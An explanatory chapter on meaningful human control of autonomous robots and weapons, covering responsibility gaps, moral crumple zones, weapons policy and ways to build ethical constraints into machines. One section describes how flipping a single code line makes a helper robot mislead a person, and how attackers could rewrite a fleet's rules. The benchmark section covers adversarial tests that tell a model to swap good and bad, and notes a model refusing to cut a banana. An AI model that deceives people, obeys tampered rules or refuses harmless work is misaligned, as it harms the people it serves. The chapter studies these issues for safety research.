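It is harder to decide whose reasons count. They need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities even if its owner would like to ignore them, and it can still be under human control because the rules express human reasons. But people who accept the tracking condition may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and so about whether a particular car meets it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, address this problem for cars that switch between human and automated driving. They compare tracking with an established account from traffic psychology, which separates planning a trip, choosing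 manoeuvres and handling the vehicle from moment to moment. A car could, for example, respond to its driver's plan to reach the airport but ignore her wish not to frighten a cyclist on the way.

Tracing means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one designer or user who properly understands it. That person must be in a position to know what the system can do, how its use may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

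The idea is familiar from drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to chains of people. Before relying on a collision-avoidance system, a pilot ought to check that it will let her take the actions she may need to take. If its designers made that check impossible, the responsibility may lie with them.

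The same person must have both parts of the understanding. Suppose the robot's makers know that its scanner often misses crutches, but assume that the hospital will decide where the robot is safe to use. The hospital's manager accepts that the decision is hers, but believes that the scanner detects crutches. Everyone has acted in good faith and the makers have the necessary knowledge, yet nobody both understands the danger and feels responsible for dealing with it. A long manual would not necessarily help, because the manager has to understand the limitation, not just have a document that mentions it.

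A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. A commander might seek a military advantage by using a weapon that she knows cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what she wants for reasons she understands. The attack is unlawful, and she is plainly to blame. Their standard is meant to ensure that somebody is in charge, whether or not that person's aims are decent.

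### Two nights in the corridor

The difference between this standard and the control regimes is clearest when they lead to opposite conclusions. On the first night, the delivery robot asks a nurse whether it may pass some visitors. She has answered dozens of these requests, and nobody has told her that the software labels every standing group as visitors. This time the group is a resuscitation team, but she presses yes and the robot drives in among them.

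The nurse was in the loop, but the request and her answer would have been the same if the people had been visitors. The reason for staying away therefore had no influence on the outcome, and the arrangement fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Horowitz and Scharre's description of a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, which is roughly what the nurse's job has become.

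On the second night, the robot works alone. The hospital's head of logistics has tested it for weeks and knows that it can detect people but cannot tell what they are doing. She has therefore set it to stop well short of any group and turn back if the group has not moved after a minute. It will also turn back for visitors who are only chatting, and she has accepted the delay. She has signed for these settings and knows that patients may blame her if the settings prove wrong. At three in the morning, the robot meets a resuscitation team, stops and goes back the way it came.

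Nobody approved or watched that movement, so humans were out of the loop. Yet the robot responded to a good reason for keeping clear, and its movement could be traced to someone who understood the machine. On this account, the robot was under meaningful human control, at least for that kind of encounter.

The account requires that tracking be demonstrable and verifiable, so a company cannot meet the condition just by pointing to a manager who once approved some settings. The head of logistics would need test results from crowded corridors as well as a signature. She could also make the condition easier to meet by changing the building, for example by adding a service passage for robots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the similar example of separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

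### Four properties that a designer can work with

Tracking and tracing do not tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore derived four more practical properties. A system under meaningful human control should have these:

1. A moral operational design domain. This extends the operational design domain from where a system can work to where it ought to work. The robot may be able to enter a room where a family is sitting with a dying relative, but it should not.
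2. Compatible representations. People and machine need pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits that fit together. In a car, it is dangerous if the driver believes that the car is in charge while the car's software is relying on her.
3. Ability and authority to match responsibility. The people who answer for the system must be able to influence it and have the right to do so.
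4. Explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

The third property has a compact form, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work by Flemisch and others:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

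People should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and responsibility only for tasks over which they have authority. A hospital porter in the basement with a stop button for six robots and no camera has the authority to stop any of them, but can hardly tell when he should. If the hospital makes him responsible for collisions, it breaks this rule. A car that warns its driver only at the last second also breaks the rule, because she has full authority to take the wheel but no time to do so.

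The order also shows how the hospital could fix the problem. It could give the porter a camera and fewer robots, which would raise his ability, or stop holding him responsible for collisions he could not have seen. A new clause in his contract would do neither. Ability can also fade, as it does when drivers rarely drive, so the hospital would have to recheck the balance periodically.

The first property is harder to build. Software can keep a robot out of a mapped ward, but it cannot easily detect that a family wants to be left alone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundary will remain unclear, partly because people disagree about where it lies. They want people to decide when a system may cross it and whether to use the system at all.

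For the fourth property, they recommend recording all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. Such a record could show that one engineer chose the scanner, another set the passing distance, and a manager allowed the robot to run during visiting hours. It would not show how to divide the blame among them, but it would make it much harder for each to claim that somebody else had decided. The record could also protect people. *Human-controllable AI*, a 2025 review chapter, argues that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage.

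### The responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their conditions to prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The worry is about harm for which somebody would clearly have been responsible if a person had done what the machine did. Ordinary bad luck can also leave nobody to blame, as when lightning cuts the power and a patient trips in the dark, but few people would find that puzzling.

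Suppose the delivery robot goes on learning after the hospital buys it. Over several months it learns that people step aside sooner if it does not slow down, and so it gradually stops slowing down. One afternoon it knocks over a patient on crutches, who can't step aside in time, and she breaks her wrist. Nobody wrote a rule that told it to drive at her. The argument for a gap then goes like this:

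1. Nobody could foresee or control the robot's harmful act.
2. A person is morally responsible for an act only if she could foresee and control it.
3. The robot cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for the act.

Andreas Matthias put forward the best-known version of the responsibility gap argument in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for defects and the user for misuse, because the maker has fixed what the machine will do and the user can learn it from the manual. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so Matthias argued that its makers and users lose the control that would make it fair to blame them. He did not think society would realistically give up such machines, so he expected it to have to face this gap.

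Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and considered who could be held responsible for the crime. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose the wrong targets, and the more independent it is, the less they can predict what it will do. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. The machine cannot properly be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow added the premise that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

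The first premise is the easiest to attack. In 2019 Johannes Himmelreich argued that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, because they command it. An officer can decide whether to send out a weapon and where to send it. The hospital has the same kind of control over its robot, which makes no trips unless somebody lets it.

Foresight also comes in degrees. If tests indicate one collision in 20,000 trips and the hospital plans 40,000 trips a year, its managers should expect about two collisions a year. They cannot know which patients will be hurt, but they know roughly how much risk they are accepting on the patients' behalf. Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can reply that this makes the managers responsible for running a risk, but not for breaking this woman's wrist. She could add that if the robot keeps learning, the collision rate found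 in the hospital's tests may no longer apply.

That reply has some force, but it also shows that the hospital was wrong to let the robot's behaviour change without testing it again. The drunk driver is likewise a reason to doubt the second premise, since he is responsible without being in control at the moment of the crash. Responsibility depends on whether somebody had control early enough and knew enough to use it. The makers knew that the robot would go on learning, even if they did not know what it would learn, and they could have set a fixed minimum distance between it and people.

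The harder case is a hospital that did everything it reasonably could, including retesting the robot every week, and still had the accident. Nobody seems to be at fault, but it is not obvious that this leaves a responsibility gap, because careful people sometimes cause accidents with ordinary trolleys too. In 2022 Peter Königs challenged defenders of the gap to say more precisely when it arises. The challenge is fair, because if someone was careless we can blame them, and if nobody was, the accident looks much like other bad luck. Defenders have to find cases in between, and the most convincing are probably those where one person has the knowledge and another has the duty to act, as with the maker who knew about the crutches and the manager who did not.

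Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) questions the third premise by distinguishing three senses of "responsible". An act may be attributable to someone because it expresses her character. She may have to answer for it by giving her reasons, or she may be accountable, so that others can sanction her. Tigard suggests that some of our practices of holding responsible can extend to machines. For example, we can trace a fault to a robot's own workings and correct it or take the robot out of service.

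This is true, and correcting the robot may be what future patients need most. But hospitals also repair faulty lifts, and nobody thinks that a repaired lift has taken responsibility. The patient with the broken wrist may want someone to explain what happened and admit that it should not have happened. A robot could print an apology, but it would not be admitting anything. The third premise therefore seems likely to be true of present machines.

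Königs also asked why a gap would matter, and he rejected Sparrow's claim that it would violate the requirements of just war. If the concern is that makers will become careless when nobody can blame them, statutes can give them a reason for care by making companies pay for harm their machines cause, without finding anyone morally at fault. Some statutes do this for vehicles. Compensation does not settle criminal responsibility, however, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A government that names a responsible person without giving her that kind of control may treat her unfairly and may also lose in court.

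### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility for harm is unclear, institutions often blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person the moral crumple zone, after the front part of a car, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, a human operator takes the moral and legal blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and its makers rather than the operator. She published the fullest version of the argument in 2019.

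One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had actually closed, so the operators believed that it had. They were relying on a panel that other people had designed, though what followed was easy to describe as operator error.

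Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots took over an aircraft whose state they did not understand. They put it into a stall and did not recover. The pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that an account limited to those mistakes omits the role of the automation, which had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then left them to fly the aircraft when flying it was hardest.

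The same thing could easily happen to the nurse. If the robot injures a member of the resuscitation team, the record will include her pressing yes, but is less likely to include how many requests she had that night or who chose the word "visitors". Requiring her approval may have done more to protect the hospital and the maker than the people in the corridor. A company with this incentive might even prefer to keep a person in the loop after it has stopped expecting her to catch mistakes.

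The nearest operator is not always a scapegoat. In the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the test car's operator and not Uber, which fits Elish's pattern, but the operator was watching television when she had a duty to watch the road. She and the company can both be to blame. The inequality of ability, authority and responsibility offers a rough test of whether an operator is a scapegoat. Investigators can ask what an attentive person in that seat, with the same information and time, would probably have managed to do. If the answer is very little, the responsibility belongs further up the chain.

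### Rules for weapons

The states that started the discussion of meaningful human control have not made it a binding rule. The United States has its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

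These definitions depend on who selects the target, which makes clear which loop is meant. An air-to-air missile that steers itself towards an aircraft chosen by the pilot is semi-autonomous, even if it needs little help on the way. The definitions do not specify how much control is enough. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows for a system that nobody supervises during an attack, provided that people used enough judgment beforehand. The British training card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* notes that, in its policy, the United States commits to a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. Britain's policy is that its weapons will always operate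 under human control.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.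 This can be consistent with the doctrine because it describes current practice, but it is hardly a commitment to keep a human in the loop in the future.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation, which reported that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked the exact target, apparently some propane tanks. If so, responsibility for attacking the station seems easy enough to trace, because people chose it. Responsibility would be much harder to trace if the operators had sent the drone towards a town and left the rest to the software.

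The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons, much as the American directive does, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. They typically do this by comparing sensor readings such as heat, shape or speed with a stored target profile. The ICRC wants states to adopt binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. It would restrict the development and use of the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons fits the tracing condition closely, because people cannot properly answer for a weapon whose effects they cannot understand.

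States had two chances in autumn 2026 to act on proposals of this kind. In September they agreed on basic elements of a definition. The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it.

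The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an AP report, quotes campaigners who saw the decision as another two years of delay. They have a point, since the same consensus rule will apply when the experts finish their work.

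## How rules of conduct are built into robots

The hospital robot that turned back from a resuscitation team followed a rule the head of logistics had set in advance. Writing such a rule means turning a wish like "give people room" into something a program can apply.

An ethical constraint is a limit that people place on a machine's actions for the sake of those affected, rather than to help the machine complete its task. For example, a hospital might forbid its delivery robot from passing within a metre of patients, accepting slower deliveries for the patients' sake. A rule against starting a trip with a low battery is not an ethical constraint, because it only helps the robot finish its round.

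### Three forms of constraint

A programmer could write the one-metre rule in three forms. As a hard constraint, it rules out every action that would break it, and the robot picks the best of the actions that remain. As a ranked rule, it can be broken only to obey a rule with higher priority. The hospital might rank "do not obstruct an emergency" above it and "deliver on time" below it. As a penalty, it adds points to any action that breaks it, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total. Passing a patient too closely might add 3 points, each minute of delay 1 point and blocking an emergency team 100 points.

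Suppose the robot comes up behind a patient on crutches in a narrow stretch, where it can pass her only at a distance of sixty centimetres. In one case, waiting behind her would make a blood sample four minutes late. In another, a resuscitation team is approaching from behind, and the robot can get out of the team's way only by passing her.

| Form of the one-metre rule | The sample would be four minutes late | The robot is blocking the team |
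|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Waits | Stays behind her and blocks the team |
| Ranked rule | Waits | Passes her |
| Cost | Passes her, because 4 is more than 3 | Passes her |

The cost version would have waited if the delay had been two minutes. A designer who doesn't want a longer delay to change that decision could raise the cost of passing to 1,000 points, which no ordinary delay would outweigh. But 1,000 also outweighs the 100 points for blocking the team, so the robot would stay in the team's way. Changing one weight can change decisions the designer was not thinking about.

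Hard constraints can leave a robot with no permitted action. If a robot must stay at least a metre from a patient and she steps within that distance, it breaks the rule whatever it does next. A constraint on the robot's own movement, such as "do not move while anyone is within a metre", is safer because it always permits standing still. Limits on speed and force near people can take the same form.

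The most famous ranked rules are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. In the story, a robot sent to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool runs in circles around it because the order and the danger balance. The robot behaves as if breaking each law carried a penalty to be weighed against the others. Under a strict ranking, it would have gone in, since obedience comes before self-protection.

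### Written rules and learned conduct

In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted methods by the source of the machine's conduct. In a top-down method, people write down principles and the program applies them. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns from examples or from feedback on its own attempts. Hybrid methods combine the two.

A delivery robot could, for instance, learn from recordings of hospital porters. It might pick up courtesies nobody had thought to write down, such as slowing beside a half-open door. It would also pick up the porters' habit of squeezing past visitors when they are late, and the hospital could not find that habit by reading a list of rules. Written rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

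Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson combined machine learning with rules. Their program learned ethical principles, which then guided a humanoid robot that reminded patients to take their medication. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes their proposal to check such a machine with an "ethical Turing test", which compares its choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. A pass shows that the machine made the same choice as that ethicist, which is reassuring only if other people would agree with the choice.

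### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a separate component that checks a robot's actions before the robot carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, named it after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within bounds. Their governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the motors or weapons that perform it. They built a prototype in a simulator for armed robots, and it worked through each proposed attack like this:

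1. It turned sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark".
2. It compared those statements with a list of prohibitions. If any prohibition applied, it blocked the attack.
3. It checked whether at least one rule of the mission obliged the robot to attack. If none did, it blocked the attack.
4. It searched for the weapon and firing position that would neutralise the target with the least collateral damage, and gave up if the damage was too great for the military value of the target.

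When the governor blocked an attack, it reported the reason so that the planning software or a human commander could try something else. Prohibitions from the laws of war went into a long-term store that nobody could change without a second person's key. Rules for a single mission went into a short-term store.

The design combines two of the forms of constraint. The prohibitions are hard constraints that rule out some attacks, and the design then weighs the damage from the remaining attacks to find the least damaging one. A hospital could apply the same order, using punctuality only to choose between routes that are already acceptable.

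Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he believed the framework could extend to service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, name eldercare robots and robot nannies among the machines that need enforced moral standards. The framework's prohibitions would transfer fairly easily, but its obligations would need more thought, because a hospital delivery robot that moved only when a rule obliged it to would make few deliveries.

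Faulty perception is a more serious difficulty, because the governor applies its rules to statements about the corridor, not to the corridor itself. If the software never produces the statement "resuscitation team ahead", a prohibition on approaching resuscitation teams has no effect. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that it was a major assumption that machines would one day identify targets accurately.

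Their treatment of doubt is still worth copying: the robot may attack only if it is sufficiently sure what the target is. In the hospital, a robot that protected people only when it was 90 percent sure they were patients might fail to protect a patient in an ordinary coat. It would be safer for the robot to treat everyone as a patient unless it is 90 percent sure that they are not.

### Winfield's consequence engine

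Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried evaluating a robot's possible actions by their predicted results. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), they gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. For each action the robot could take next, the engine predicts what will happen to the robot and any person nearby, and scores the danger.

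In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then takes an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. In this example, it moves ahead and right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. A hard constraint against touching people would have ruled out the only action that saves her.

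In the trials, the robot and the "human" were both small wheeled robots. The "human" could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, so a near collision was enough to turn it away. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough for ten seconds of each of about 30 actions.

The robot succeeded in every run with one endangered "human". The team then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reported that in 33 runs the robot rescued one "human" in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14.

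The robot had time to rescue at least one "human" in those 14 runs. Winfield saw in the videos that it would set off towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one, and lose so much time that both fell in. He called this dithering. The engine started afresh every half second with no record of its earlier choice, so when the two dangers were nearly equal, a tiny change could reverse the robot's direction. The successes came from small accidental differences in position and starting time.

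A rule for breaking ties would have prevented most of this. Winfield and colleagues left one out because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide that the robot should save the younger person, but a weaker reason against a rule to finish the rescue already under way, or to toss a coin once and stick to the result, since neither values one person above the other. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov's later robots carry a random element for this purpose. Leaving the rule out also had a moral result, because in 14 runs both "humans" fell in when the robot could have saved one.

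The trials tested how the robot chose its actions, not how it perceived its surroundings, because an overhead camera system supplied everyone's position and the programmers supplied the location of the hole. The engine also modelled the "human" as continuing in a straight line. Frequent updates corrected small errors in that prediction, but a patient who stops to greet a friend is harder to predict.

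In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, on Robohub, Winfield argued that consequences are a practical basis for robot ethics because a simulation can estimate them, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue. This seems right about virtue, but Arkin's list of prohibitions is already a crude ethics of duty, and a program can check whether an action is prohibited without predicting what will happen ten seconds later.

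### Proving that a program follows its rules

Thirty-three trials can reveal faults but can't rule them out. Model checking is a stronger method, in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of another program. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied it to a consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

The rewritten engine uses ranked rules. It first keeps only the actions with the lowest total danger to humans. Among those, it keeps the ones with the least danger to the robot, then picks the action that brings the robot closest to its goal. Winfield's wheeled robots had used weighted scores, which give the same choices if the designer picks suitable weights, but ranked rules make the priorities much easier to check.

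Model checking needs a finite number of situations, so the team replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid containing a hole in the middle, one robot and two humans. They could not prove that the humans never fell in, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove the narrower result that, for each human, if the robot believed she was in danger and that it had a safe path to her, it never came to believe that she had fallen in.

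The check also exposed a weakness in the robot's behaviour. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second fell in with a probability of about 72 percent, even though no rule favoured the first. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal, and from there it could not reach the second human in time. The 72 percent figure comes from a very crude grid and is not an estimate for real corridors.

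Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without any surroundings. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. The engine never selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless all the other actions would too.

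The proof is about as certain as knowledge of a program gets, but it covers only the robot's beliefs and predictions, and it takes the simulator's output as given. A robot whose scanner misses a pair of crutches could satisfy every proven property and still knock the patient over. An earlier proof by Dennis, Fisher and two other colleagues has the same limit. It showed that the software controlling an autonomous vehicle never carries out a plan that is unethical according to its beliefs if it has an ethical one, and otherwise picks the least unethical plan.

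The engine also looked only one action ahead, so it could move somewhere that left it with only bad choices. It could not adjust to context or express exceptions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a robot might reasonably come a little too close to someone to avoid being destroyed, but a strict ranking of humans above robots forbids that. People also had to supply the priorities, since the proof shows only that the program follows them.

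### Turning an ethical robot against people

The ability to predict harm can also help a robot cause it. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) with two small humanoid robots, one playing a human in a guessing game and the other its assistant. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant knew the correct button and predicted where the "human" was heading. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one.

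For each of these five actions, the program calculated how good the predicted result would be for the human, *q*ₕ, and for the robot, *q*ᵣ. It then chose the action with the highest overall value *q*. One line of code determined what *q* meant:

| Version | Line of code | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*ₕ | Pointed out the correct button when the "human" went the wrong way |
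| Competitive | *q* = *q*ᵣ | Took the correct button for itself |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*ₕ | Pointed to the wrong button when the "human" was going the right way |

In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots, provided that laws prevented their misuse. In their 2018 version, they seriously doubted that it was wise to build ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. The risks they consider are a dishonest manufacturer, a user or technician who changes the settings and, worst of all, a hacker who alters the rules of a whole fleet. Ordinary robots are vulnerable too, but they argue that explicit ethical rules let an attacker control everything by changing a few lines of code.

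The demonstration is convincing for robots that choose actions by a single score, but less so as a reason to leave ethical rules out. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, so an attacker would still have most of what he needs if its ethical rules were removed. The danger also depends on the form of the constraint. Reversing the sign of a penalty for harm produces a robot that seeks harm. Deleting a prohibition from a governor is also dangerous, but the robot then continues its deliveries without that protection rather than seeking out patients to harm.

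To make tampering harder, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest fixed settings, encryption, and a check of the rules against a secure server, though they doubt that these would stop a determined attacker. If the check fails, the whole robot should shut down according to the 2016 version of their paper, but carry on without its ethical rules according to the 2018 version. Shutting down seems better for a hospital robot, which can safely stand still, but not for a car at motorway speed.

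### Rules in plain English

Arkin's and Dennis's programs need exact conditions, but most moral rules are not exact. When a writer asked roboticists in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, one objection was that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, can now apply a rule written in ordinary words to a description of a scene.

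Google DeepMind tried this in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a system that let robots with one arm find their own tasks to practise. They gave it a list of rules called a robot constitution, which had three main parts. Foundational rules adapted Asimov's laws. Safety rules steered the robots away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Embodiment rules described the robot's physical limits, such as its maximum load and its single arm. (The rule against attempting two-handed jobs is mostly there so that the robot doesn't waste its time, so it is hardly an ethical constraint.)

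The system applied the rules twice. One model described what the robot's camera showed, and a second, with the constitution in its instructions, proposed tasks. A language model then checked each proposal against the constitution and either assigned it to a method of carrying it out or rejected it with a reason. Over seven months, the system ran 53 robots in four buildings and collected about 77,000 trials, usually with one person supervising three to five mobile robots.

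The constitution is written as a list of hard constraints, but it does not guarantee that the robot will obey them. A governor blocks an action every time it finds a prohibition against it in its list. A language model given the rule "do not handle sharp objects" becomes much less likely to propose picking up a knife, but nobody can prove that it never will. Ahn and colleagues say that such models come with no guarantees on safety, however well people instruct them, and they added conventional safety controls to the robots.

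### The ASIMOV benchmark

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of test questions for measuring how well such models judge what a robot should not do. Semantic safety here means common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

The benchmark uses generated scenes because nobody can safely stage thousands of dangerous ones. One model suggested hazards to add to ordinary pictures from homes and offices, such as a small child beside the robot, and another edited the pictures. The first model then wrote a context and several instructions, some harmless and some not. For the second part of the benchmark, it turned reports of 338,265 injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023 into questions. The third part consists of dilemmas, some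 from science fiction. People voted on the right answers to 1,140 of the questions used for evaluation.

Whether a robot should follow an instruction depends heavily on context. Cutting a table leg with a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but is plainly wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.

Sermanet and colleagues also used the generated scenes to write constitutions. A model drafted a rule for each scene, and another procedure merged thousands of rules into a shorter list. They call this approach bottom-up, but it produces a text that people can read and edit, so it is closer to a hybrid in Wallach and Allen's terms. A further procedure looked for a situation in which a rule would give a bad result and amended the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

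They then measured how often Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model agreed with the human votes. They ran it normally, and again with instructions to swap good and bad while still obeying its constitution:

| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two short lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
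| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline score of 84.3 percent is therefore an average that includes the sabotaged model. In normal use, the best generated constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and the comparison is uneven because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 percent, while six generated rules raised it to 94.7 percent.

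Rules help most when the underlying model has gone wrong, and specific rules help more than general ones. "Do not leave the fenced area" keeps its meaning even if a model has good and bad reversed, but "act as a good person would" does not. However, specific rules take more words. The 128 amended rules run to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and few hospital managers would read them all. This undermines one of the main reasons for writing rules in plain English, which is to let people check them. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters performed nearly as well, averaging 82.3 percent.

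Amending the rules did not always improve them. Five rounds of amendments raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, but ten rounds lowered the score for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent.

In a live test, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items, a failure of common sense caused by the vague word "fragile". It also refused to let someone cut an egg because of the rule "I should avoid harming living things". That refusal is less clearly a mistake, since some people object to using animals for food. A score on this benchmark measures agreement with the people who voted, and another group might have voted differently.

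Rules can also still conflict. The merging procedure was meant to reject new rules that clashed with earlier ones, but amended rules tended to become general and similar to one another, and Sermanet and colleagues left detecting conflicts to future work. When a constitution has 128 unranked rules, the model has to decide case by case what to do if "follow instructions carefully" conflicts with "avoid causing distress".

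They also tested constitutions against commands from a model that attackers had already tricked. A separate model checked seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign. It gave the right answer in five cases without a constitution or special instructions, and in all seven with any of several constitutions. Better instructions without a constitution also brought it to seven, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having an independent check. Seven cases is a very small sample, and the check relied on camera pictures that the attacker had not altered. A constitution cannot help if the robot lacks the information to recognize a danger, for example if it is told only to deliver a cake and the cake is a bomb.

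Google has since replaced the model in these tests, so the percentages are out of date, but benchmark designers are still working on the weaknesses. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added video and tested limits set for a particular robot, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kilograms. On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic along with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks a person for help. These tests are better suited to hospitals, where a robot should often call a nurse.

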